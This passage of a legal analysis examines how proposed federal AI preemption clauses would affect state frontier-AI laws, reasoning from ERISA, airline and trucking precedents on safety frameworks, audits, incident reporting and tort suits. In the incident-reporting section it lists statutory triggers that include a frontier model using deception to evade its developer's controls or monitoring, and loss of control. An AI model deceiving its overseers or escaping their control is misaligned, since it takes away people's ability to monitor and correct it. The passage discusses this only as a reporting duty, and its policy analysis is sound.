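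The requirement to publish basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and supported languages, has a better chance of surviving the narrow clause than other parts of the state laws. These facts have little to do with catastrophic risk. California could argue that they are ordinary product information, and under SB 53 the rest of the law stays in force if a court invalidates one part. A developer would reply that the requirement covers only models large enough to raise concerns about catastrophe, and that a list of permitted uses is itself a safety measure. Both arguments are reasonable, but California would gain little by winning.

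### Redrafting a state law in neutral terms

A state that lost its framework law could not get around preemption by passing it again with "frontier developers" changed to "any company that trains software with more than 10^26 operations". The new law would still act only on frontier developers, so it would fail the reference test.

Courts have also resisted this kind of drafting under other preemption clauses. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which involved a federal law that stops states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court held that this law preempted California's ban on selling certain meat because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

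A more serious redraft would also cover other dangerous businesses. Suppose a state required every large company whose products or operations could foreseeably kill more than 50 people to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor each year. This hazard law would cover chemical plants, dams and laboratories that handle pathogens as well as frontier developers. It would pass the reference test because it could operate even if frontier developers did not exist. Under *Dillingham* it might pass even if most of the companies it covered were frontier developers, as long as it actually applied to others.

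The connection test is a bigger obstacle. Under the narrow clause, a judge would ask whether the hazard law governs a central matter of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does, because it requires developers to plan for a catastrophe and specifies what the plan must cover. It could also interfere with uniform management of that risk, since each state could require a different plan for the same model.

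In *Gobeille*, Vermont required health insurers and other payers to report medical claims data. Six of the eight justices held that ERISA preempted this requirement for benefit plans, even though it did not target them. According to Steptoe's *ERISA Preemption Is Alive and Well*, the majority considered reporting, disclosure and recordkeeping essential to ERISA's uniform system. A duty to publish a safety plan is a similar kind of requirement, so a "relates to" clause could preempt it too.

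The state's best response would be to cite the part of *Mackey* in which a general law survived preemption even though it burdened benefit plans. But Georgia's garnishment statute did not regulate how trustees ran a plan, and ERISA depended on state procedures to collect debts. The hazard law does regulate how developers manage risk, and a federal AI statute might not depend on state safety plans. The narrow clause would therefore probably preempt the hazard law as applied to frontier developers, though the state could presumably keep enforcing it against the chemical plants.

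The result under the broad clause is less certain, even though that clause covers more. The narrow clause names the very activity that the hazard law regulates, but AI is only one of many hazards the law covers. A developer would rely heavily on *Morales*, which rejected an exception for general laws. But a court would also need some way to stop the broad clause from canceling ordinary safety law whenever a company uses AI, and it could reasonably spare laws that treat AI like any other hazard.

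A state would have better prospects if it changed the subject of the law rather than the list of companies. For instance, it could require all AI developers to publish how accurately their models answer medical questions. That requirement has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it would probably survive the narrow clause. The broad clause would cover it, because the requirement applies only to AI.

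A state could also use incentives instead of requirements. The U.S. Supreme Court let states alter incentives in *Dillingham* and *Rutledge*. For example, a state could offer a voluntary safety certificate to any hazardous business, which would probably survive under both clauses. But it would achieve less than a requirement, since the developers with the weakest safety practices would have the least reason to apply.

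### Rush Prudential: outside review of a company's decision

An audit involves an outsider in decisions that a company would otherwise make alone. The closest ERISA precedent concerns another Illinois law, which gave patients an independent review when a health maintenance organization refused to pay for treatment.

Debra Moran had coverage from one of these organizations, Rush Prudential, through her husband's employer. She developed pain and numbness in her right shoulder, and her doctor recommended an unconventional operation by a surgeon who was not affiliated with Rush. Rush decided that the operation was not medically necessary and offered standard surgery instead. Moran demanded the independent review and sued when Rush did not provide it. She paid for the operation herself and asked Rush to reimburse her $94,841.27. A court ordered the review, and the independent doctor found that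 the operation had been necessary. Rush still refused to pay.

In *Rush Prudential HMO, Inc. v. Moran* (2002), Justice Souter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that it was "beyond serious dispute" that an Illinois law regulating HMOs related to employee benefit plans. The law did not apply to the plans themselves, but it affected them "indirectly but substantially" because a plan that bought HMO coverage had to accept an extra layer of review. Souter reached this conclusion even though he had written *Travelers*, which narrowed the clause, seven years earlier. He spent only a paragraph on it because the main dispute was over ERISA's exception for insurance regulation.

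The Court upheld the law under that exception by a 5–4 vote. Rush argued that it provided health care and was therefore not an insurer. Souter answered that Rush was both a health care provider and an insurer, because it took a fixed fee and bore the cost if a patient became seriously ill.

Rush also argued that the review was a form of arbitration, and that it gave patients a remedy Congress had left out of ERISA. Souter thought it was more like a second opinion. The reviewing doctor decided only whether the treatment was medically necessary, and the patient could recover no benefits beyond those ERISA already let her claim. Justice Thomas and the three other dissenters thought the review was too much like arbitration to escape preemption.

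An AI auditor in Illinois can only report on compliance and make recommendations, whereas the doctor in the state's medical reviews could overrule the insurer. This difference might help the state in a dispute over conflicting remedies, like the one in the last part of *Rush Prudential*. It does not help the state show that the law doesn't relate to the object, because the extra layer of review was enough to establish that relation there.

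The case also makes a neutral audit law harder to defend. Illinois's medical review law related to benefit plans even though it did not single them out. A general requirement that hazardous businesses hire safety auditors would add a similar layer of review to a frontier developer's decisions. But a law requiring every large company to have its financial accounts audited should survive, because it would not interfere with decisions about catastrophic risk.

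### Whether any AI bill has a comparable exception

None of the AI bills considered so far has an exception that would protect state audit requirements from preemption the way ERISA's insurance exception protected Illinois's medical review law. ERISA's exception preserved an existing body of state insurance regulation, which included the Illinois law. States have no comparable body of law on the training of advanced AI.

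The most common exception in the AI bills is for generally applicable laws. It would not save the frontier laws, which apply only to AI developers. It could save the hazard law described above, though a developer would argue that the state wrote that law with AI in mind.

New York could also make a weak argument that the exception for sector-specific regulation in Blackburn's draft covers the RAISE Act, because the state's bank and insurance regulator administers it. Under the rule Souter applied in *Rush Prudential*, a law regulates insurance only if it is "specifically directed toward" the insurance industry, and the RAISE Act is directed at companies that train AI models. Even copying ERISA's insurance exception word for word into an AI bill would not save New York's framework requirement or Illinois's audit requirement.

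The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave states their best argument by exempting state rules on activities after a model's release. Illinois could have argued that its yearly audits mostly concern models already in use, but the audits check compliance with a framework that governs testing and decisions before release. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state AI laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. Bullock expects that courts would look at how a law works in practice and would probably hold it preempted if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops models.

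The FRONTIER Act would leave Illinois less room, because it expressly covers outside auditing. The Act also has its own audit requirement, so a judge who looked to the statute's purpose would find that Congress treated audits as central.

### Verdicts

| State duty | Narrow test clause | Broad test clause |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize the tests the developer chose | Falls | Falls |
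| Publish basic facts about a new model | Contested | Falls |
| Run tests that the state prescribes (no state requires this yet) | Falls | Falls |
| Hire a yearly independent auditor | Falls | Falls |
| The framework and audit duties, in a law that covers all hazardous businesses | Probably falls | Contested |

The "falls" verdicts are about as firm as a forecast of this kind can be. They hold whether or not courts apply the presumption against preemption, which could hardly save laws that regulate the clause's exact subject. They would also hold under Scalia's proposal in *Dillingham* to treat the clause as defining a field, because these laws plainly regulate how developers manage catastrophic risk.

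If Congress enacted either test clause without an accompanying federal scheme, a state's most promising response might be the constitutional objection that critics raised against the 2025 moratorium.

The conclusions about the hazard law are much less certain, because no state has tried this approach and the outcome would depend heavily on how many other businesses the law covered. A court would be less sympathetic if it suspected that the state had included dams and chemical plants only to reach AI companies.

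Preemption would probably not end the frameworks, since the major developers published them before any state required it. But a developer could then weaken its framework without giving a reason, or ignore it without risking a penalty under these state laws. Illinois's audits would be the larger loss. They begin in 2028, so a clause that took effect in 2027 would cancel them before the first one.

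## Incident reporting

All three state laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. Either test clause would preempt these requirements because they apply only to frontier developers. It is less clear what a state could still learn through reporting laws that cover every business. In a close precedent under ERISA, the Supreme Court stopped Vermont from applying a general reporting law to employee benefit plans.

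### What developers must report, and how fast

The duty covers critical safety incidents. In the text of the RAISE Act amendments published by the New York State Senate, these are:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
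- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only deception can trigger a report before harm occurs. If a thief copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
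|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers of any size | Frontier developers of any size | Frontier developers of any size |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
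| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |

The California deadlines come from the statute as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, New York's from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's from Levi and colleagues. The gap between California and the other two is wider than the difference in deadline length, because the 72 hours can start before the developer is sure that an incident happened.

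In California and New York, an incident report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Large developers in both states must also submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York requires these summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule.

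California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York requires a copy of the federal report when it goes to the federal authorities, but California does not.

### Whether anyone has filed a report

California was the only state that required incident reports in 2026, and public records do not show whether any developer filed one. The state exempts the reports from its public records law. Legislators and the governor may see them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that their copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

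The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as January 1, 2027, and lists none as filed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it may reveal little, especially if there were only one or two incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

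New York's first summary is not due until January 2028, so a federal clause that took effect during 2027 could end the state reporting duties after the public had seen only one summary, from another state.

### Gobeille: Vermont's claims database

In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Co.* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Vermont database of health care claims. The state wanted to know what care its residents received and how much that care cost, so it required insurers, hospitals, government agencies and others to send in their records. A regulation specified which data to send and how to format and code them. Payers with fewer than 200 members in Vermont did not have to report. Almost 20 states had similar databases or were building them.

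Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, paid for its employees' health care through a self-funded plan that covered more than 80,000 people across all 50 states. Only 137 of them were in Vermont, so the plan did not have to report. But Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which processed the plan's claims, served several thousand people in Vermont and had to report on all of them, including Liberty Mutual's 137.

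In August 2011 Vermont subpoenaed Blue Cross's files, threatening a fine of up to $2,000 a day and a suspension of up to six months from doing business in the state. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to comply, partly because it feared that disclosing members' confidential information would breach its fiduciary duties. Liberty Mutual then sued. Vermont won in the trial court but lost 2–1 in the Second Circuit and 6–2 in the Supreme Court.

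Both sides accepted that Vermont's law passed the reference test, since it applied to everyone who paid for health care, but it failed the connection test. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, explained that ERISA, which does not guarantee any particular benefits, protects workers by making plans keep records, disclose information to members and file annual reports with the Labor Department. Plans that break these rules can face civil and criminal liability. Kennedy concluded that reporting was a central matter of plan administration, and that Vermont was regulating it directly.

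Vermont made three arguments in reply, and Kennedy rejected all of them:

- Liberty Mutual had not shown that reporting cost it anything. Kennedy answered that a plan need not wait until it faces many inconsistent duties. Even if every state adopted the same rules, plans would still have to deal with many different agencies.
- Vermont's law had a different purpose from ERISA's reporting rules, which protect the money in benefit plans. Kennedy thought this made no difference, because Vermont was still regulating how plans report.
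- States have always protected public health. Kennedy replied that the presumption against preemption could not save a law that entered "a fundamental area of ERISA regulation".

Kennedy wrote, however, that the analysis "may be different" for a law, such as a hospital tax, whose enforcement requires incidental reporting by benefit plans.

Law professor Ronald Mann called the majority's analysis cursory in *Justices strike a blow against state health-care data collection*. The analysis is probably weakest where it relies on the Labor Department's authority, since the department had supported Vermont. The department's lawyers are listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2015).

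Justice Thomas joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution lets Congress displace as much state law as ERISA's clause covers. A state could quote him in a challenge to the broad test clause.

### Breyer's suggestion and Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Breyer also agreed with the majority, but wrote separately to explain how states could still get the data. He worried that 50 states could each ask self-funded plans, which covered 93 million Americans, for different information in a different form. He suggested that states ask the federal Labor Department instead. It could write reporting rules that met the states' needs, including some rules for particular states, and share the data it collected. It could also authorize a state to collect its own data. Breyer thought federal officials would be better than judges at resolving conflicts between state rules.

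In her dissent in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (2016), Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, called it "unsettling" to leave states dependent on a federal agency's goodwill. The Labor Department had little reason to take on work unrelated to ERISA's goals.

She also thought the majority had defined the central matter too broadly. In her view, ERISA preempts state reporting rules that, like its own, are meant to reveal mismanagement and unpaid benefits. Vermont did not ask for information about plan finances. Liberty Mutual also had not shown any real burden, since Blue Cross already had the data and was apparently sending it to the state for other self-funded plans without protest.

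Ginsburg had the better argument on the burden, at least on this record. Breyer reasonably worried about 50 different reporting forms, but nobody had proved that the differences were costly, and the Court could have waited for a plan that could.

### What happened to the state databases

After the ruling, states could no longer compel self-funded employer plans to report, though hospitals and ordinary insurers still had to. According to Ginsburg, self-funded plans supplied about 20 percent of the content of Vermont's database.

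The law firm Tucker Ellis wrote that the Court had restored the "superpower" of ERISA preemption. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Modest Proposal for Fixing Gobeille* proposed a version of Breyer's idea, in which the Labor Department would issue a rule declaring that state laws on price reporting do not obstruct ERISA. That rule would have let states collect only prices.

In December 2020, Congress chose a weaker remedy. It told the Labor Department to create a standard format that employer plans could use to report to state databases, but left reporting voluntary. Congress could do the same for AI incidents, though developers would be less likely to volunteer embarrassing reports.

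### The Michigan claims tax

Michigan's tax on health claims shows how much reporting a state can still require as part of another law. In 2011 the state imposed a 1 percent tax on claims paid for treating its residents in the state, to help fund Medicaid. The tax applied to self-funded plans and the companies that ran them. They had to file quarterly returns and keep whatever records the state treasury required.

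A trade association for self-funded plans sued. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, upheld the tax in 2014, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Gobeille*. *Sixth Circuit Declines to Expand ERISA*, from NASHP, an organization of state health policy officials, describes the case as a possible threat to every state that taxed self-funded plans.

The appeals court upheld the tax again in July 2016. In *Self-Insurance Institute of America, Inc. v. Snyder* (2016), Judge Moore read *Gobeille* as preempting only laws that directly regulate a fundamental part of plan administration. Vermont's law was meant to collect data, whereas the paperwork under Michigan's law was incidental to collecting money. She added that the association's argument would excuse benefit plans from filing property tax returns and employment records, a result no court had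 accepted. The Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal (National Law Review's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal to Michigan Tax*).

Her distinction between direct and incidental reporting is sensible, and it comes from Kennedy's own remark about hospital taxes. But two parts of the opinion may not carry over to an AI case:

- Moore relied heavily on the presumption against preemption, which many courts no longer apply to express clauses.
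- She dismissed as hypothetical the risk that 50 states would adopt overlapping taxes, although *Gobeille* had held that a plan need not wait for such conflicts to arise.

### The frontier reporting duties under both tests

Unlike Vermont's law, the state AI reporting duties fail the reference test, for the same reasons the framework duty does. Failing that test is enough for preemption under the broad clause and almost enough under the narrow one.

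Under the narrow clause, a state could argue that managing a risk ends when the accident happens, so reporting it afterward is not risk management. The RAISE Act undermines this argument because it requires a developer's safety framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which makes incident response part of managing catastrophic risk.

The state has a better argument about small accidents. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, which is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, so a state could claim that this part of the duty is ordinary accident reporting. The developer would answer that a model that has escaped control, or whose weights have been stolen, poses a catastrophic risk even if it has not yet caused a catastrophe. The developer's argument is stronger, so this part of the duty is probably preempted.

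The duties also fail the connection test. A developer that discovers an incident would have 15 days to report it in one state and 72 hours in two others, and would have to report to four agencies. It could meet the shortest deadline everywhere, but under *Gobeille* even identical state duties would be a problem. Ginsburg's narrower test would not save the state duties either if the federal statute had its own reporting duty, because the state and federal reports would serve the same purpose.

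Even a national rule would not give developers a single deadline. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a deadline of two days for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

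Some of the states' reporting arrangements would survive because they are voluntary. The public could still report incidents, and California could still encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file ownership statements and pay a share of its AI office's costs. Unlike Michigan's tax, the fee applies only to frontier developers, so the broad clause would preempt both the fee and the statements. The narrow clause is harder to apply, since ownership statements have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the fee funds enforcement of the rest of the act, most of which the narrow clause would preempt.

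### If federal law required no reports

*Gobeille* relied on ERISA's own reporting rules, so a state might argue that the result should change if Congress preempted state incident reporting without requiring any itself. The result would not change for the frontier laws, because they fail the reference test whether or not there is a federal equivalent. The state's remaining argument would be the constitutional objection to preemption without a federal scheme.

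The lack of a federal reporting duty would matter more for a general law, because a judge would have less reason to treat reporting as a central matter. A developer would point out that the Labor Department had exempted self-insured health plans from annual financial reporting, and that Kennedy considered such decisions federal ones. The state could answer that the Department made a decision about reporting when it granted the exemption, and that Congress makes no such decision by passing a statute that never mentions reporting. I think the state's reading is better, and it fits *Dillingham*, where the absence of federal rules on apprentice wages helped California.

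A federal duty could also leave gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the Great American AI Act did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, so it would have covered some events that the state laws miss. But its definition of a reportable incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer. If Congress combined that definition with a "relates to" clause, a developer might not have to report such deception to any government.

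### Breach notices and other general duties

Many state reporting laws do not mention AI. All 50 states require companies to notify people when their personal data has been stolen. California hospitals must report serious errors, such as surgery on the wrong body part, within five days, or within 24 hours if there is an urgent threat to safety. Under California's *Health and Safety Code section 25510.1*, businesses that must file follow-up notices under a federal law on chemical releases use a form approved by the state office that also receives AI incident reports.

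Breach notification laws would survive the narrow clause. They protect customers from fraud, have almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and would work the same way if there were no frontier developers.

The broad clause leaves more doubt, but breach-notice laws probably survive it. Stolen customer data might include chatbot conversations, and *Morales* rejected the idea that general laws are automatically safe. But the duty to notify depends on whose data was stolen, and a shoe store would have to send the same notice. Moore's point about tax returns and employment records also applies. If a clause about AI canceled breach notices whenever the company ran an AI system, it would cancel most of them.

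A state could go further and require every hazardous business to report any accident that kills or seriously injures someone. This law would be closer to Vermont's, because its purpose would be to collect information. Under the narrow clause, the outcome is contested and would depend largely on whether the federal statute had its own reporting duty. Under the broad clause, the law would probably survive, because it would treat an AI accident like a chemical leak, and requiring a report after an accident does not control how a company builds its models.

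If the state added stolen model weights to its breach-notice law, the addition would be less likely to survive preemption. The broad clause would preempt the addition because the new rule would apply only to AI. Whether the narrow clause would preempt it would be contested, because the rule would cover companies with much smaller models, but protecting weights is also a standard part of a frontier developer's safety framework.

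| State duty | Narrow test clause | Broad test clause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | Falls | Falls |
| The same duty, where the accident hurts only a few people | Probably falls | Falls |
| Large frontier developers submit summaries of internal risk assessments | Falls | Falls |
| Large frontier developers file ownership statements and pay fees | Contested | Falls |
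| All hazardous businesses report serious accidents | Contested | Probably survives |
| All businesses notify people whose personal data was stolen | Survives | Probably survives |

### One incident under both clauses

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, intruders break into a large frontier developer that offers its models in all three states. They copy the weights of its newest model and the account details of 40,000 customers. On March 20 they use the model to shut down the computers of a hospital in Fresno, California, and two patients die. Investigators tell the developer on March 22 that its model was involved.

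Without a federal clause, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident because nobody had been hurt, but the developer would still have to notify affected customers under state breach laws. After March 22, it would have until March 25 to report to New York and Illinois and until April 6 to report to California. If the attackers still threatened other hospitals, it would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

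Under the narrow clause, the developer could ignore all the frontier deadlines. If New York sued for the first-violation penalty of up to $1 million, the developer would very probably win with a preemption defense. The breach notices would still be due. The hospital would also have to report the deaths if they counted as reportable events under California's hospital law, because that duty does not depend on what caused the computers to fail.

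The broad clause would preempt the requirement to file frontier reports for the same reason. The developer might also refuse to send the breach notices, arguing that the stolen accounts were part of an AI system. It would probably lose, but a lawsuit could delay the notices for months, by which time they would be of little use to people whose passwords had been stolen.

In either case, the state's emergency office might hear about the deaths from the hospital or the police, but nobody would have to tell it that a frontier model was out of its developer's control. A federal reporting duty could fill that gap and might work better than the state laws. Under the June draft, a developer that noticed the break-in on March 1 might have had to report the theft itself by March 16, four days before the attack. If Congress enacted the clause without such a duty, officials would have to rely on the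 developer to report voluntarily or on what investigators could find out.

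## Lawsuits over harm caused by AI

State officials enforce the safety duties in the frontier laws, so accident victims would normally sue under older, more general laws. They could allege negligence (the developer failed to take reasonable care), product liability (it supplied a defective product), breach of contract, or a violation of the state's consumer-protection statute. A "relates to" clause would block some of these suits but not others, depending mainly on what the suit challenges and whether Congress exempted generally applicable laws.

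A developer would also have to show that "a law" in the test clauses includes judge-made rules. ERISA defines "State laws" to include court decisions, but the test clauses don't define "a law". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a suit over a death caused by a boat propeller, the Supreme Court read "a law or regulation" in a boating statute to mean only statutes and regulations. It relied partly on another section of the statute that preserved common-law liability. The test clauses have no such section, and in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* the Court applied the airline act to a judge-made rule. The forecasts below therefore assume that common law counts. If a court disagreed, negligence and contract suits would survive under both clauses.

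### Pilot Life: a general rule used against a benefit decision

In March 1975 Everate Dedeaux hurt his back at work in Gulfport, Mississippi. His employer had bought its disability plan from the insurer Pilot Life, which decided who received benefits. Pilot Life paid Dedeaux for two years and stopped, then restarted and stopped his payments several times over the next three years. In 1980 he sued under Mississippi law for breach of contract in bad faith, breach of fiduciary duty and fraud. He wanted damages for the missing benefits, $250,000 for distress and other harm, and $500,000 in punitive damages. He did not bring any of the claims that ERISA provides.

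All nine justices ruled against Dedeaux, even though the rules behind his claims applied far beyond benefit plans. O'Connor (1987) wrote that nobody disputed that his claims related to a benefit plan, because each one concerned the "improper processing of a claim for benefits".

He argued that Mississippi's bad-faith rule fell within ERISA's exception for insurance regulation. O'Connor answered that a law regulates insurance only if it is "specifically directed toward that industry". Mississippi's rule was too general to qualify because it allowed punitive damages for serious breaches of any contract, and earlier cases had involved a doctor who failed to attend a birth and a company that delivered the wrong amount of cabled money. Most of the AI bills instead have an exception that protects laws because they are general, so the same bad-faith rule would have a good chance of surviving under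 them.

The Court's other reason was that ERISA has its own remedies. A plan member can sue for benefits due, ask a court to clarify future rights, and sometimes recover attorney's fees. O'Connor concluded that Congress had chosen these remedies deliberately and meant them to be exclusive. In Aetna Health v. Davila (2004), the Court extended this reasoning to any state claim that duplicates, supplements or replaces ERISA's remedies. An AI statute that let victims sue developers under federal law could therefore displace state suits too, unless it expressly preserved them, as Blackburn's draft does.

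### Benefit decisions and the quality of care

*Pilot Life* did not settle whether a health plan's member can sue under state law over bad medical treatment. Managed care made this question difficult because the company that pays for treatment often influences it too. Lower courts mostly distinguished decisions about benefits, which ERISA protects from state lawsuits, from the quality of the care a patient receives.

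King (1992), in *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc*, held for the Fifth Circuit that ERISA preempted the parents' wrongful-death claim over the death of a fetus. Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her in the hospital during her pregnancy so that he could monitor the fetus. United HealthCare, which controlled costs for her plan, refused and approved ten hours a day of home nursing instead. The fetus went into distress and died while the nurse was off duty. The Congressional Research Service's *ERISA's Impact on Medical Malpractice and Negligence Claims Against Managed Care Plans* (2008) summarizes the reasoning: United had given medical advice, but only in the course of deciding what the plan would pay for. The court found the claim preempted even though ERISA offered the parents no damages.

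In *Pacificare of Oklahoma, Inc. v. Burrage* (1995), by contrast, the Tenth Circuit held that a malpractice claim was not preempted. After Barbara Davidson died, her daughter sued Pacificare, an HMO, mainly claiming that a doctor in its network had treated Davidson carelessly while acting as its agent and that Pacificare had mismanaged the plan. The trial judge dismissed the mismanagement claim as preempted but let the malpractice claim proceed, and the appeals court agreed with him. A jury could decide whether the doctor had been careless by looking at what happened between doctor and patient. The possibility of a plan having to pay a judgment was not enough to make the claim "relate to" it.

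A respectable argument against this result was that an HMO promises its members care of a certain quality, so a malpractice suit compares what the plan promised with what it delivered. The Tenth Circuit listed five trial court decisions that had accepted some version of this argument and nine that had rejected it.

A company-wide policy is harder to classify. In *Bauman v. U.S. Healthcare*, a health plan approved only 24 hours in the hospital after a birth. The baby went home, fell ill the next day and died of meningitis. Her parents challenged both the discharge policy and the doctor's conduct, and the Third Circuit still treated their claims as being about quality of care, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ruling decided only whether a state or federal court should hear the case, so it is weaker evidence than *Pacificare* of what "relate to" means.

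#### The same line in an AI case

The narrow test clause would protect only decisions about managing catastrophic risk. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose of a common drug, a jury could decide whether the developer had been careless without considering how it assessed the risk of pandemics or large cyberattacks. That suit resembles Davidson's and should survive preemption.

A suit after a catastrophe would look more like Corcoran's. If a terrorist used a frontier model to make a pathogen that killed thousands of people, the victims' families would argue that the developer had tested the model too little, or had released it despite worrying test results. The narrow clause covers decisions about testing and release, and a verdict for the families would set a standard for how every developer makes them.

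The families would still have serious arguments. In *Dan's City*, the Supreme Court warned against assuming that Congress meant to leave injured people without a remedy. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court let a federal jury award punitive damages under Oklahoma law against the operator of a plutonium plant, although only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. It relied heavily on evidence that Congress had expected state-law suits to continue. But *Silkwood* did not involve a relates-to clause, and nothing in the narrow clause suggests a similar expectation. The developer has the better argument, though I doubt many judges would be comfortable accepting it.

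The attack on the Fresno hospital described in the last section falls between these examples. Two patients died, far fewer than the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. But their families would probably claim that poor security had let thieves copy the model's weights, and state law treats weight security as part of managing catastrophic risk. The outcome of their suit would be contested.

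### Wolens: the airline's own promises

If Congress enacted the broad clause without any federal safety duties, courts would more likely look to the airline cases. The most useful one for lawsuits concerns a frequent-flyer program. In 1988 American Airlines limited the seats that members could book with mileage credits and added dates when they could not use credits at all, applying both changes to credits they had already earned. Members sued in Illinois for consumer fraud and breach of contract, and the state's highest court allowed both claims. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Morales*, but it allowed them again because it thought frequent-flyer programs were peripheral to running an airline.

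In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens*, Ginsburg (1995) rejected the idea that the airline act protects only an airline's essential operations. The consumer fraud and contract claims both related to rates and services, but she distinguished them because the act bars states from enforcing a "law". Illinois's consumer fraud statute set the state's own standards for how airlines could market themselves, so the act preempted it. The act did not preempt the contract claim, which only held the airline to its "own, self-imposed undertakings".

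The vote was 7–1 on the fraud claims and 6–2 on the contract claims. Justice Stevens would have allowed both kinds, while Justices O'Connor and Thomas would have allowed neither.

The airline statutes also contained an old provision preserving "the remedies now existing at common law or by statute". It supported the contract claims but did not save the fraud claims from preemption, even though the fraud statute applied to every business in Illinois. Ginsburg read the provision together with the preemption clause, so that states could enforce an airline's own terms but could not impose theirs. A general saving clause may therefore not preserve every general law.

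The test clauses use the same verb as the airline act, "enforce", so a customer who sues a developer for breaking its subscription terms should have a good argument that neither clause preempts the suit. This would help few accident victims. For example, a patient harmed when a developer's model shuts down a hospital has no contract with the developer. Developers also write the terms and rarely promise much in them.

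A state that sued a developer for exaggerating its safety tests would probably lose under the broad clause, because a judge would follow *Wolens*, but would probably win under the narrow clause, because a judge would be more likely to follow *Dillingham*.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and grounded flights across the country. Passengers sued CrowdStrike, rather than the airlines, for negligence and public nuisance. Most wanted to recover the cost of hotels, new tickets or lost work, and one described anxiety, chest pains and headaches.

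In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Inc.* (2025), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the passengers' suit. He reasoned that the airline act would have blocked the same claims against the airlines, because the claims concerned ticketing, rebooking and baggage, and that the passengers could not avoid the act by suing a supplier, even one that sold the same service to other industries. Pitman also thought that liability would significantly affect airline services, since security companies would change how they served airlines and probably charge them more. The passengers had said they hoped to help prevent future mass shutdowns, and he counted this against them as a sign that the suit was meant to change industry practice.

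The Fifth Circuit affirmed on May 20, 2026, in a one-word decision that it chose not to publish as a precedent (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Incorporated*, 2026). In June, the passengers asked the full court to review the panel's decision (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

Pitman's point about prices is the weakest part of his opinion. Almost any damages award raises somebody's costs, and *Travelers* held that higher costs alone do not make a state law relate to an ERISA plan. The rest of the opinion is more troubling for AI lawsuits, because it let a software company use a clause written for airlines. Under the narrow test clause, a cloud provider that had stored stolen model weights but never trained a frontier model might win protection by arguing that a suit against it relates to a frontier developer's management of catastrophic risk.

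Pitman did recognize an important limit, which is that courts generally let people sue over physical injuries caused by operating or maintaining an aircraft. In *Hodges v. Delta*, the Fifth Circuit found no sign that Congress had even considered displacing such claims. Congress also requires airlines to carry insurance for bodily injury, which would make little sense if nobody could sue them for it. The resulting distinctions are subtle. The Tenth Circuit let a passenger sue after an airline employee negligently pushed a beverage cart down the aisle. But the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim from a passenger who blamed a blood clot on cramped seating, reasoning that more leg room would affect fares.

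If Congress enacts the broad clause to encourage investment and competition, these injury cases are the best precedents for someone hurt by an AI system, because the statute might have as little to do with bodily injury as the airline act did. The cases help less under the narrow clause, since managing catastrophic risk consists largely of preventing injuries.

### Montgomery: what a safety exception can do

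Shawn Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer at the side of an Illinois road when a truck veered and hit it. Doctors had to amputate his leg. The truck belonged to a small carrier, Caribe Transport II, which the freight broker C.H. Robinson had selected. Federal regulators had given the carrier only a "conditional" safety rating, partly because of its crash record and the qualifications of its drivers. Montgomery claimed that C.H. Robinson was negligent in choosing the carrier.

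The trucking statute preempts state laws related to the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers, and two lower courts ruled for C.H. Robinson. But under the statute's safety exception, the preemption clause does not restrict "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles".

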